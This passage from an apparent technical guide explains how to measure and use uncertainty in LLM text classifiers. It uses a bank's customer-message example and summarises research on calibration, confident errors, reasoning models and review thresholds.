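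These are exam questions, and the same pattern may not appear in bank messages. Still, an AUROC measured on all messages may not hold in a particular region. Measuring it for each region takes many labels. With the 12 errors and 18 correct labels from the delivery example, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.94. The sample from outside the uncertain groups is also essential, because a model can be wrong with low uncertainty throughout a region.

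### Finding failing groups automatically

Researchers call the search for such regions "slice discovery". Most slice discovery methods start from known errors instead of uncertainty, so they need labelled data from the beginning. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods searched recorded categories, while later ones such as Spotlight and Domino look for clusters of errors in a model's internal representations. Researchers have applied the later methods mostly to images, and to a few text tasks such as sentiment analysis.

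With text, it is also hard to describe what the examples in a cluster have in common. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) searches for combinations of words that tend to occur with errors. In systems that answer questions about pictures, it found patterns suggesting trouble with counting. *SEAL* (2022) is an interactive tool that finds groups of examples with high error rates and suggests a description for each group.

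In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the work for human annotators. They used online comments from a toxicity dataset and its predefined groups, such as comments that mention women or comments that readers disagreed with. An annotator labels whether a comment belongs to the group, a small classifier learns from the labels, and the program then selects the comment the classifier is least certain about for the annotator to label next.

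Groups such as *female* and *christian*, whose members tend to share vocabulary, took a few hundred answers to learn. The *disagree* group was harder. The best classifier identified its members with 85.8% accuracy after 250 of a possible 12,504 answers, while a simpler one needed 1,000 answers to reach 83.0%. Accuracy depends on how common a group is, so these figures are hard to interpret alone. The experiment also tested whether a program can learn the boundary of a known group, which is easier than finding an unknown group where the model fails. For a bank, this method would be most useful for collecting the rest of the messages in a region after someone has named it.

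### Calibration within regions

A model can be unreliable in a region and still be well calibrated there. In the delivery example, the model gives its top label a probability of about 0.48, which implies an error rate of about 52%. That is within the measured interval of 25–58%, so the model's confidence is already an adequate warning to users.

Regions where the confidence is too high are more dangerous. Classifier B, from the earlier comparison of calibration and discrimination, was perfectly calibrated overall, but only 80% of its labels were right on 100 top-up messages where its confidence was 0.95. **Multicalibration** rules this out by requiring calibration within every group in a chosen collection. In each group, 95% of the labels with a confidence of 0.95 must be right. The groups may overlap, so one message can be in both "about top-ups" and "written in the app".

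Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied this to language models. They formed groups by clustering text embeddings or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involves mathematics. The basic algorithm then corrects the confidences on a labelled sample:

1. Round the confidences to a fixed grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
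2. For each combination of group and confidence level, compute the gap between accuracy and confidence.
3. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of the items, and shift its confidences by that gap.
4. Repeat until no large gap remains, since a correction to one group can disturb another that overlaps with it.

This would lower classifier B's confidence in the 100 top-up messages from 0.95 to 0.80 and raise its confidence in the other 500 messages in the confident group to 0.98. The labels stay the same, so there are still 200 errors. But the top-up messages now rank below the other 500, which raises AUROC from 0.78 to 0.81. Ordinary recalibration couldn't separate these two sets of messages, because it treats all messages with the same confidence alike.

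The basic algorithm overfits when a group has few labelled items at some confidence level. Detommaso and colleagues' improved version corrects larger sets of items at a time and stops when the error on separate data stops falling. They tested it on MMLU exam questions with four models. The table gives the typical gap between confidence and accuracy within a topic, in percentage points, as the square root of their average squared gap:

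| Topic | Uncorrected | One correction for all topics | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Ethics | 42 | 15 | 14 |
| Security | 39 | 19 | 15 |
| Religion | 30 | 26 | 25 |

A single correction for all topics achieves most of the gain. Multicalibration adds about a point in most of these topics and four points in security.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B. On MMLU, ordinary recalibration cut the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.137, and multicalibration by topic cut it further to 0.127. Adding groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it contained expressions of doubt, lowered the score to 0.112.

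An example from Fedorova and colleagues shows why the choice of groups matters. After multicalibration by topic, 87 answers about computer security had an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%. The model had considered several plausible answers in 34 of these cases, and it was right in only half of them, compared with 91% of the other 53. The errors in the two groups cancelled out in the topic's average. Fedorova and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so a typical case is probably less extreme.

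All of these figures come from question answering. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) includes tests on a BERT classifier of online comments, while *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites an earlier finding that multicalibration has little effect on tabular data. It is sensible to try ordinary recalibration first, then check whether any important region still has a large gap. Using a separate cut-off for each group applies the idea of multicalibration to prediction sets.

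### Two sources of uncertainty

Once the bank knows where the errors are, the right fix depends on why the model is uncertain there. Researchers usually distinguish two sources:

- **Aleatoric uncertainty** comes from ambiguity or randomness in the task itself. A customer who writes only "Where's my card?" may be reporting a late card or asking how long delivery takes, and more training wouldn't reveal which.
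- **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce.

Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, give tomorrow's temperature as an example of the first and the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2 as an example of the second. GPT-4o mini got that digit wrong, although the answer is fixed.

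*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) illustrates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with the example of a patient who sees several doctors. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, and epistemic if every doctor is confident but their diagnoses contradict one another.

Entropy can separate the two sources. Run several models, or several versions of the prompt, and compare the entropy of their average prediction with the average of their entropies:

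entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

The two cases from the earlier example of reordered prompts have the same average, but the formula tells them apart:

| Probabilities in run 1 | Probabilities in run 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

### Varying the examples in the prompt

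Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, used this formula for classification with labelled examples in the prompt. For each text, they drew several random sets of examples. With each set, they generated ten outputs by beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations, and combined the outputs' label probabilities into one distribution. The average entropy of these distributions measures the uncertainty within a set of examples, and the disagreement term measures the uncertainty between sets.

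They tested both as ways to detect Llama 2's errors. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter version, with at least one example of every label in each prompt:

| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC, within sets | AUROC, between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.592 | 0.721 | 0.693 |
| Financial news sentiment | 0.537 | 0.804 | 0.659 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.938 | 0.851 | 0.697 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 0.852 | 0.727 | 0.682 |
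| AG News topics | 0.838 | 0.662 | 0.571 |

Uncertainty within sets identified errors better than uncertainty between sets on all five datasets. It was also less affected by bad examples. When the prompt for the emotion task contained examples from the grammar task, the 13-billion-parameter model's AUROC for uncertainty within sets fell only from 0.686 to 0.673. The AUROC for uncertainty between sets fell from 0.599 to 0.497, which is no better than chance.

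In another test, they removed two of the six emotions from the label set, so some texts had no correct label. Uncertainty within sets separated those texts from the rest with an AUROC of 0.658 for the smallest model and 0.592 for the 13-billion-parameter model, so it is only a weak sign that a label is missing.

Researchers use the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" inconsistently. Ling and colleagues call the uncertainty within sets of examples epistemic, because they attribute it to the model and its settings, and the uncertainty between sets aleatoric, because it comes from the data in the prompt. Heiss and colleagues, who compare different models, call the average entropy aleatoric and the disagreement between models epistemic. Under Ling and colleagues' definition, "Where's my card?" would have purely epistemic uncertainty if every set of examples gave probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, even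 though the message is ambiguous. When reading such results, it is safer to rely on what the researchers varied than on what they called the uncertainty.

### Comparing the model with people

Having several people label the same texts tests for ambiguity more directly. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* for yes-or-no labels from 14 political science studies. They each labelled 100 texts per study, and 13 language models labelled the same texts with the same instructions.

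The models disagreed with one another mostly where the people did. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where *p* is the share of models that answered yes, so two dissenters among 13 models give 0.26. In the seven studies where the people agreed most, disagreement among the models averaged 0.075 on texts with a unanimous human label and 0.250 on texts that split the three people. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

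The link is less consistent for a single model's stated probabilities. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked three models for the probability of each label and compared the entropy of those probabilities with the agreement among human annotators. On news sentences rated as factual, opinionated or mixed, annotators agreed more when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had lower entropy. The relationship was weaker for Qwen3-32B. On hate speech it was uneven for all three models, although annotators agreed most on the texts where the models were most certain.

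*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the spread of a model's ratings of chatbot answers correlates only weakly with the spread of human ratings, and not at all for some qualities, such as verbosity. So a model's uncertainty about a text is some evidence that people would disagree about it, but not enough to make asking people unnecessary.

In the delivery example, the bank could have a second employee label the 30 checked messages independently. Suppose the two employees disagree on 9 of the 12 messages counted as errors and on only 2 of the other 18. Then most of the "errors" are messages that people interpret differently, and a better model probably wouldn't help much. If the two had agreed on all 12, the problem would more likely be the model or its instructions.

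### Why the two sources don't separate cleanly

One objection is that ambiguity depends on what information the classifier receives. Heiss and colleagues give the example of predicting from a house's price and size whether it will sell within a month. Many houses that match on both have different outcomes, and that uncertainty looks irreducible until someone adds the location. Similarly, "Where's my card?" may stop being ambiguous if the classifier can see that the bank posted the card three weeks ago.

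When label definitions are unclear, it is just as hard to tell whether the model lacks knowledge or the message is ambiguous. If the bank has an unwritten rule that all questions about a late card belong under *card arrival*, the model lacks knowledge that staff have. But a message about a late card is also ambiguous to anyone who reads only the label names. One sentence in the prompt stating the rule could resolve the uncertainty.

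The measured "epistemic" uncertainty also depends partly on arbitrary choices in building the ensemble. Heiss and colleagues point out that disagreement among the models changes with the learning rate, the random starting values and whether each model trains on all the data or a different sample of it. If the models all lack the same information, they may not disagree at all.

But even an imperfect separation can be useful. Heiss and colleagues adjust an ensemble with two numbers, one for how spread out each model's probabilities are and one for how much the models differ. They fit both numbers on labelled data. On six text-classification tasks, their method reduced the size of prediction sets by up to 20% compared with existing calibration methods, and closed up to 40% of the gap between AUROC and 1.

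### Matching the remedy to the cause

For a bank, a practical diagnosis is to change one thing at a time and see whether the errors in the region go down:

| What the bank finds | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Staff disagree about the same messages | Overlapping labels or too little information | Clarify or merge the labels, or ask the customer |
| Staff agree because of a rule the prompt leaves out | Missing instructions | Add the rule to the prompt |
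| The label changes with the examples in the prompt | Unsuitable examples | Use more examples, including both confusable labels |
| Staff agree, but better instructions and examples don't help | Limited model | Use a better model or fine-tune one |
| Staff say that no label fits | Missing label | Add a label |

Some evidence supports each of the main remedies. To make labels clearer, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, adding explicit rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three annotators, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the annotators, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions. The same three annotators wrote the new rules and relabelled texts they had seen before, so other annotators would probably improve less.

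We can compare the next two remedies using Ling and colleagues' results. Including an example of every label in the prompt raised accuracy in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 6 points. With such examples in both prompts, moving from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 70-billion-parameter version raised accuracy by 4 to 21 points. These models are old, and a current one may gain less from either change.

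The bank should measure the effect of any change on fresh messages, and thirty are too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 40% to 20%, staff would need to check about 80 messages from the region before the change and another 80 after it.

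## Where uncertainty fails to reveal errors

All the methods described so far look for errors where the model is unsure. If a bank's classifier assigns a message the wrong intent with 0.97 confidence, the message goes to the bottom of the review queue. Reviewing enough messages to reach it would mean also reviewing most of the correctly labeled ones.

The most direct count of such errors in classification comes from Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, who ran Jev on three public datasets with 50 to 150 labels. The table shows the labels to which Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.8:

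| Dataset | Items | All errors | Confident labels | Wrong confident labels | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (customer requests) | 1,000 | 90 | 849 | 28 (3.3%) | 31% |
| MASSIVE (voice-assistant requests) | 1,000 | 167 | 735 | 43 (5.9%) | 26% |
| TREC (types of question) | 500 | 139 | 169 | 13 (7.7%) | 9% |

On CLINC150, staff who checked every label with confidence below 0.8 would miss 28 of the 90 errors. They would miss a smaller share on TREC, mainly because Jev's confidence there was seldom 0.8 or higher.

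High confidence is a much weaker sign that a label is correct when it comes from a weak classifier. Joy also tested Laya, an open model with about 421 million parameters, which got only 23% to 29% of the labels right. Of the labels it gave with a confidence of at least 0.8, 27% to 51% were wrong.

Some confident errors are correct answers that the reference labels mark as wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), correcting such cases raised the measured accuracy of two models by three and four points and substantially improved their measured calibration.

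### Where confident errors come from

**Misread label names.** CLINC150 groups its 150 intents into ten broad domains, and Joy also asked Jev to choose a domain for the same 1,000 messages. Jev did worse on domains than on intents, although domains should be easier because anyone who knows the right intent can look up its domain. Its accuracy was 68.3% on domains and 91.0% on intents, and its ECE was 0.137 on domains and 0.020 on intents.

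One customer wanted help paying an electricity bill. Jev gave the right intent, *pay bill*, a probability of 1.00. For the domain, it favoured *utility*, which in CLINC150 means tools such as a calculator, and gave the right answer, *banking*, a probability of zero. The message was clear, so there was no reason for the probabilities to spread out.

**Misleading cues.** *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) tested whether models can tell if one Japanese sentence follows from another, with three possible labels. Wrong labels generally had lower confidence than right ones, and the two 70-billion-parameter models made relatively few confident errors. Some of the remaining confident errors were on pairs of similarly worded sentences where the second didn't follow from the first. The similar wording probably led the models to the wrong label. In Banking77,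 the words "lost card" could also lead a model to the wrong label when the message is from someone who has found their card.

**Mistakes in the training labels.** A fine-tuned classifier can learn consistent mistakes from the people who labelled its training data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 scanned documents whose creators never specified where some categories end. The resulting labelling errors are consistent across the training, validation and test data. A model trained on these labels repeats the errors with high confidence, and its test accuracy doesn't reveal them because the test labels contain the same errors. Software that looks for labelling errors by comparing labels with a model's predictions also misses them, because the predictions match the wrong labels, so the audit relied on human review.

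### Why more samples don't help

Sampling more answers from a model gives a better estimate of its probabilities, but those probabilities may be wrong. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.97, ten samples will all have that label 74% of the time, and a hundred samples will include it about 97 times.

Taking the majority of several sampled answers can make an uncertain error look more certain. Suppose each answer has a 60% chance of being a particular wrong label and a 40% chance of being right. The majority is then wrong 68% of the time with 5 answers and about 93% of the time with 51.

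*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model's repeated answers to a question agree but are wrong. The data came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

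The participants wrote their own prompts, so their results also show whether a different prompt exposes the errors. For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them. But only two or three participants tried a typical question, and a few of the answer keys may be wrong.

Adding a model from another company helps less than one might hope. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions:

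| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 3.2 |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain letters. Opus's excess over chance could still be luck, but those of the other two models are too large for that.

Changing the order of the options revealed more inconsistency. Ding ran 48 questions with the options in three orders, and GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in all three for only 56% of the questions, so part of the agreement among its samples came from the position of the options. Option order may matter less in classification. When Joy reordered the options, Jev's label changed in about 6% of comparisons on CLINC150 and MASSIVE, and in 20% on TREC.

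GPQA is also much harder than most classification tasks. The 48% error rate shows how badly agreement can fail, but Jev's 3% to 8% is a better guide to what a bank should expect.

### Misleading context

Classification prompts often contain more than the message to be classified, such as notes from the customer's file or similar past messages with their labels. If that material is wrong, the model may make a new error without becoming less certain.

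*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested this on open-ended question answering. GPT-4.1 mini wrote plausible but misleading passages for questions that already came with a supporting passage. Three models with about 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with the correct passage and 15 with the misleading one.

The key cases are questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with a misleading one. A useful uncertainty score would rise on these questions, because the passage contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. Instead, the scores stayed low, and for two of the models they clearly fell. The scores came from the tokens each model was most certain about, so they may miss doubt elsewhere in the answer.

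No comparable measurement exists for choosing among fixed labels, but the same mechanism should apply. A bank that includes past messages in its prompt can test for this effect by classifying the same sample with and without those messages. If a label changes, it is worth checking even if the model is confident both times.

### The MADE benchmark

*MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of uncertainty on a realistic classification task. The benchmark uses reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about medical devices that failed or harmed someone. Each report has an average of 8.8 labels from a set of 1,154 codes for device and patient problems, arranged in three levels.

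Because each report has several labels, an answer can be partly right. Agarwal and colleagues score each answer by dividing the number of labels shared by the model and the reference by the number that appear in either. If the right labels are A, B and C and the model returns B, C and D, the overlap score is 2/4 = 0.5. They then rank the answers by uncertainty and compute the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). A PRR of 0 means the ranking is no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 means the ranking is perfect.

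Researchers tested more than twenty models on 10,288 reports. Some were fine-tuned with a classification layer, which gives every label a probability. Others were fine-tuned to write out the labels as text. The rest were prompted with the label list and ten similar labeled reports.

| Type of model | Models | Median overlap score | Median PRR | Range of PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, classification layer | 6 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.38–0.52 |
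| Fine-tuned, writes labels | 6 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.54–0.63 |
| Prompted, no reasoning | 7 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 8 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.05–0.34 |

The PRR figures for reasoning models leave out GPT-5, because OpenAI doesn't provide its token probabilities.

The reasoning models were slightly more accurate than the other prompted models, but their uncertainty was much worse at ranking errors. Three sizes of Qwen3 come in versions with and without reasoning, which makes for a closer comparison:

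| Qwen3 version | Overlap, no reasoning | Overlap, reasoning | PRR, no reasoning | PRR, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 30B | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 235B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The overlap scores in each pair are close, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the fall in PRR.

Stated confidence was useless in this test. Agarwal and colleagues asked two models without reasoning for a confidence from 0 to 1 with each label:

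| Score | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Token entropy | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Entropy and agreement combined | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The models gave their confidence in the same reply as the labels, and asking for it separately might have worked better. Sampling did far better in Agarwal and colleagues' tests than in Cook and Song's. Agarwal and colleagues used a higher temperature, and a list of about nine labels leaves much more room for samples to differ than a single label does.

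### An unusual calibration measure

Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, had the best calibration figure in the main comparison, 0.45, although its PRR was only 0.34. This is partly another case of calibration and discrimination diverging, but the calibration measure is also unusual.

Ordinary ECE breaks down when labels are rare. Suppose a code applies to one report in 10,000 and a model gives it a probability of zero every time. The model misses every case, yet its ECE for that code is 0.0001. Agarwal and colleagues therefore look only at reports to which a label really applies. Within that group the label is always right, so the formula reduces to

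ECE₊ = 1 − (average probability given to the label where it applies),

which they then average over all 1,154 labels.

ECE₊ exposes missed labels, but it doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. A model that gave every label a probability of 1 on every report would have a perfect ECE₊ of 0. If a model gives a label a probability of 0.5 on 100 reports and the label applies to 50 of them, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its ECE₊ is 0.5.

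ECE₊ can't show that a model is underconfident overall, because it is calculated only from reports to which the label applies. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude from ECE₊ values of 0.45 and above that all the models are markedly underconfident and would send too many reports for review. For models that write their labels, a label missing from the answer counts as a probability of zero, so Qwen3's 0.45 may mostly mean that it missed fewer labels.

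### Rare labels

Read as a measure of missed labels, ECE₊ shows how quickly performance drops on rare ones. The columns group the labels by how often they occur in the training data:

| Model | Over 1% | 0.1–1% | 0.01–0.1% | Under 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, classification layer | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, writes labels | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

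When one of the rarest codes applies to a report, the fine-tuned models typically assign that code a probability of only 0.09 to 0.14.

When a model generates its labels as text, token probabilities cover only the labels it writes, so a label it omits has no uncertainty score of its own. A classification layer gives every label a probability, so a reviewer can look for labels that narrowly missed the cut-off. In single-label classification, a model that misses a rare label always assigns another label in its place, and that label has a score. The score may still show high confidence if the model gave the rare label very little probability.

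MADE is a single English dataset, and its results may depend on its long lists of related labels. The reference labels appear to come from one annotator per report, some of them from manufacturers with an interest in the outcome, and nobody has measured how consistent the labels are. For models that write their labels, Agarwal and colleagues report whichever of five token-based scores did best, which favours those models a little. But the choice of score hardly mattered for reasoning models, whose average PRR was between 0.17 and 0.19 with all five.

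### Does reasoning help or hurt?

Other researchers have found that reasoning improves uncertainty estimates. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason. On two sets of factual questions, the reasoning models' stated confidence better predicted whether their answers were right. Reasoning barely changes accuracy on such questions, so the advantage didn't come from fewer errors.

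*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models are overconfident, and that their expected calibration error (ECE) is high on datasets where their accuracy is low. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.69 for Claude and even stronger for the other models. Lower accuracy alone would produce this pattern in a model whose confidence stays high. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, many rankings between reasoning and non-reasoning modes reversed when Yang, Zhang and colleagues controlled for accuracy, so part of the better-ranked mode's advantage in raw ECE probably reflects higher accuracy.

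The studies also use different uncertainty scores. Reasoning seems to improve stated confidence, while the poor results in MADE come from token probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues didn't ask their reasoning models to state their confidence, so their results don't contradict the finding on factual questions.

Reasoning before answering may also make agreement among samples a better indicator of correctness. In Ding's data, 28% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong when it reasoned first, compared with 39% when it didn't. But the correlation between agreement and correctness improved only slightly, and that improvement could be due to chance.

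An improvement doesn't make these scores good. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected 347,496 responses from six open reasoning models to medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions. They compared stated confidence with estimators that they trained to predict whether an answer was right:

| Estimator | AUROC | ECE |
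|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Token-probability statistics | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Best hidden-state method by AUROC | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Text classifier reading the whole response | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Same classifier, with the reasoning split into steps | 0.670 | 0.148 |

Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration, but it is tiny between the two versions of the text classifier. The version with the best ECE has an AUROC only 0.002 lower than the other. More importantly, no method reached an AUROC of 0.68. The benchmark includes no sampling methods, and it tests only reasoning models, so it can't show whether reasoning helps.

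### Does the reasoning settle the answer first?

Token probabilities are probably weak at revealing errors here because the model reaches its answer during the reasoning. It then only copies that answer in the last step, so the answer's probability is high whether it is right or wrong.

Chegini and colleagues interrupted a text classifier's reasoning and found that the label's probability rose as the reasoning went on. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports the same rise in the final answer's probability for models that take images as well as text. It also reports that scores based on this probability tended to get worse at ranking errors as the models reasoned.

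*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, one with reasoning and one without, on the same questions about images. The entropy of the answer had an AUROC of 0.899 without reasoning and 0.492 with it. The entropy of the reasoning text had an AUROC of 0.647, so some of the lost uncertainty showed up in the reasoning itself, as it should if the explanation is right.

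The effect isn't universal. GLM-4.1V, a reasoning model from another family, had an AUROC of 0.716 from the entropy of its answer alone. In MADE, the largest Qwen3 model also kept more than half of its PRR when it reasoned. Comparing the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of a model can't isolate the cause, because their training may also differ. Tracking the probability within one model provides better evidence, and it supports the explanation. Nobody has run that test on MADE, and Agarwal and colleagues leave the cause open.

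### When the data change

The error rate among a classifier's confident labels can rise without any change in its confidence. Among the 600 messages that classifier B labelled with a confidence of 0.95, the 100 about top-ups had 20 wrong labels and the other 500 had 10. If an outage quadrupled the number of top-up messages, there would be 80 + 10 = 90 errors among 900 labels, so the error rate would double from 5% to 10% while the confidence stayed at 0.95.

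Uncertainty may not reveal errors on new kinds of message. If the bank launches a service that no intent in the label set covers, every label for messages about it is wrong, but the model may choose one confidently because the message contains a familiar word.

MADE is closer to real use than most benchmarks in this respect, because its training reports end in 2023 and its test reports start in July 2024. But it has no test set from the earlier period, so the results don't show how much the scores deteriorate with time. Agarwal and colleagues also dropped codes introduced after 2023, though a classifier in use would still receive reports that need those codes.

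### Compressed models

Many users run quantised versions of open models, which store parameters with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, to fit on cheaper hardware. Quantisation can leave a model's top label unchanged but alter its confidence, for example from 0.51 to 0.95, which would move a message from the top of the review queue to the bottom.

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, tested eight models of up to 8 billion parameters on nine datasets, mostly multiple choice. Depending on which of six methods compressed the models to 4 bits, expected calibration error (ECE) got worse in 58% to 67% of the 72 combinations of model and dataset. The lower figure could be due to chance, since random changes would make about half of the combinations worse. Accuracy fell in 76% to 85% of the combinations,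 which by itself tends to raise the ECE of an overconfident model.

More important for finding errors, compression narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, and the compressed models chose the same option as the originals only about 82% to 86% of the time on six of the datasets. Compression may affect larger models less. Still, results from testing an uncertainty score on the original model don't carry over to the compressed one, so the bank should test the version it will run.

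### Right labels with high uncertainty

The opposite failure costs time instead of accuracy. These are Jev's labels with a confidence below 0.8 in Joy's tests:

| Dataset | Labels below 0.8 | Already right |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 151 | 89 (59%) |
| MASSIVE | 265 | 141 (53%) |
| TREC | 331 | 205 (62%) |

If a check takes two minutes, reviewing the CLINC150 labels would take about five hours, three of them spent confirming labels that were right.

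Much of the work of reading correct labels to find the wrong ones is unavoidable. If a model is well calibrated, 60% of its labels with a confidence of 0.6 are right, and someone has to read all of them to find the other 40%. Jev's expected calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.06 on these datasets, so better calibration would save little reading. A score that better separates right labels from wrong ones would help more.

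Some of the waste is easy to remove. In the delivery example, a typical message had a probability of 0.48 for *card arrival* and 0.44 for *card delivery estimate*. If the same team handles both, the bank can add the two probabilities and treat the message as 92% certain to reach the right people.

But it should add up the probabilities it already has rather than ask the model a second question about which team should get the message. Joy compared the two approaches using the broad categories. On average, 22% to 35% of Jev's probability moved to different categories when it answered the broad question directly, compared with adding up the probabilities of the specific labels.

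### Auditing the confident labels

The bank can guard against confident errors by checking a random sample of the labels it would otherwise accept. This won't catch every error, but it lets the bank estimate an upper limit on how many there are.

If a share *p* of the confident labels is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, the bank needs enough checks to bring that chance down to 5%:

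n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3 ÷ p.

The last column of the table shows how many checks are necessary if exactly one of them finds an error:

| Error rate to rule out | Checks, none wrong | Checks, one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

The bank should fix the number of checks in advance. If it adds more each time the result disappoints, it will eventually get a clean-looking sample by luck.

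Finding no errors may also be unlikely. At Jev's confident error rate of 3.3% on CLINC150, 299 checks would find about ten errors, and 59 checks would have only a 14% chance of finding none. Once a sample contains several errors, it makes more sense to estimate the error rate. With 3 errors in 100 checks, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 1% to 8%.

Even a low limit on the error rate can allow many errors. If the bank accepts 12,000 confident labels a month, an error rate just under 1% would mean nearly 120 wrong labels.

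The limit also applies only to the average error rate across all confident labels. If one intent accounts for 1% of those labels, every one of its labels could be wrong without pushing the overall error rate above 1%, and a random check of 299 labels would include about three of them. On CLINC150, Jev labelled all seven *reminder update* messages as a neighbouring intent, *reminder*. To catch such mistakes, staff can look for repeated confusions among the errors they find, then check more messages with the same predicted label.

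Each audit covers only the messages the bank sampled and the model it tested. The bank needs a new audit if it changes the prompt or compresses the model, or if an outage changes what customers write about.

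## Recalibrating scores and deciding what to send for review

Once a label has an uncertainty score, the bank can accept the label, send the message to a person or pass it to a stronger model. For this choice, a threshold based on the cost of a review and the cost of an uncorrected error is better than a round number such as 90% confidence, which many systems use.

### A threshold from two costs

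Suppose a label has a probability *q* of being right, an uncorrected error costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and the reviewer is always right. Accepting the label costs (1 − *q*) × *L* on average, while reviewing it costs *c*. Reviewing is therefore cheaper when

1 − *q* > *c* ÷ *L*.

If a review costs 1 and an error costs 8, the bank should review every label with more than a 12.5% chance of being wrong, which means a confidence below 0.875.

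Classifiers B and C, which split the same 1,000 messages into the same two groups but attach different confidences to them, get very different results from this rule:

| Classifier | Confidences | Sent for review | Cost of reviews | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.95 and 0.575 | 400 | 400 | 30 × 8 = 240 | 640 |
| C | 0.99 and 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 200 × 8 = 1,600 | 1,600 |

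B and C rank errors equally well, but C costs two and a half times as much because both of its confidence values are above the threshold, so the rule sends none of its messages to staff. Even classifier A, which gives every label a confidence of 0.80, would cost only 1,000, since the rule would send every message to staff.

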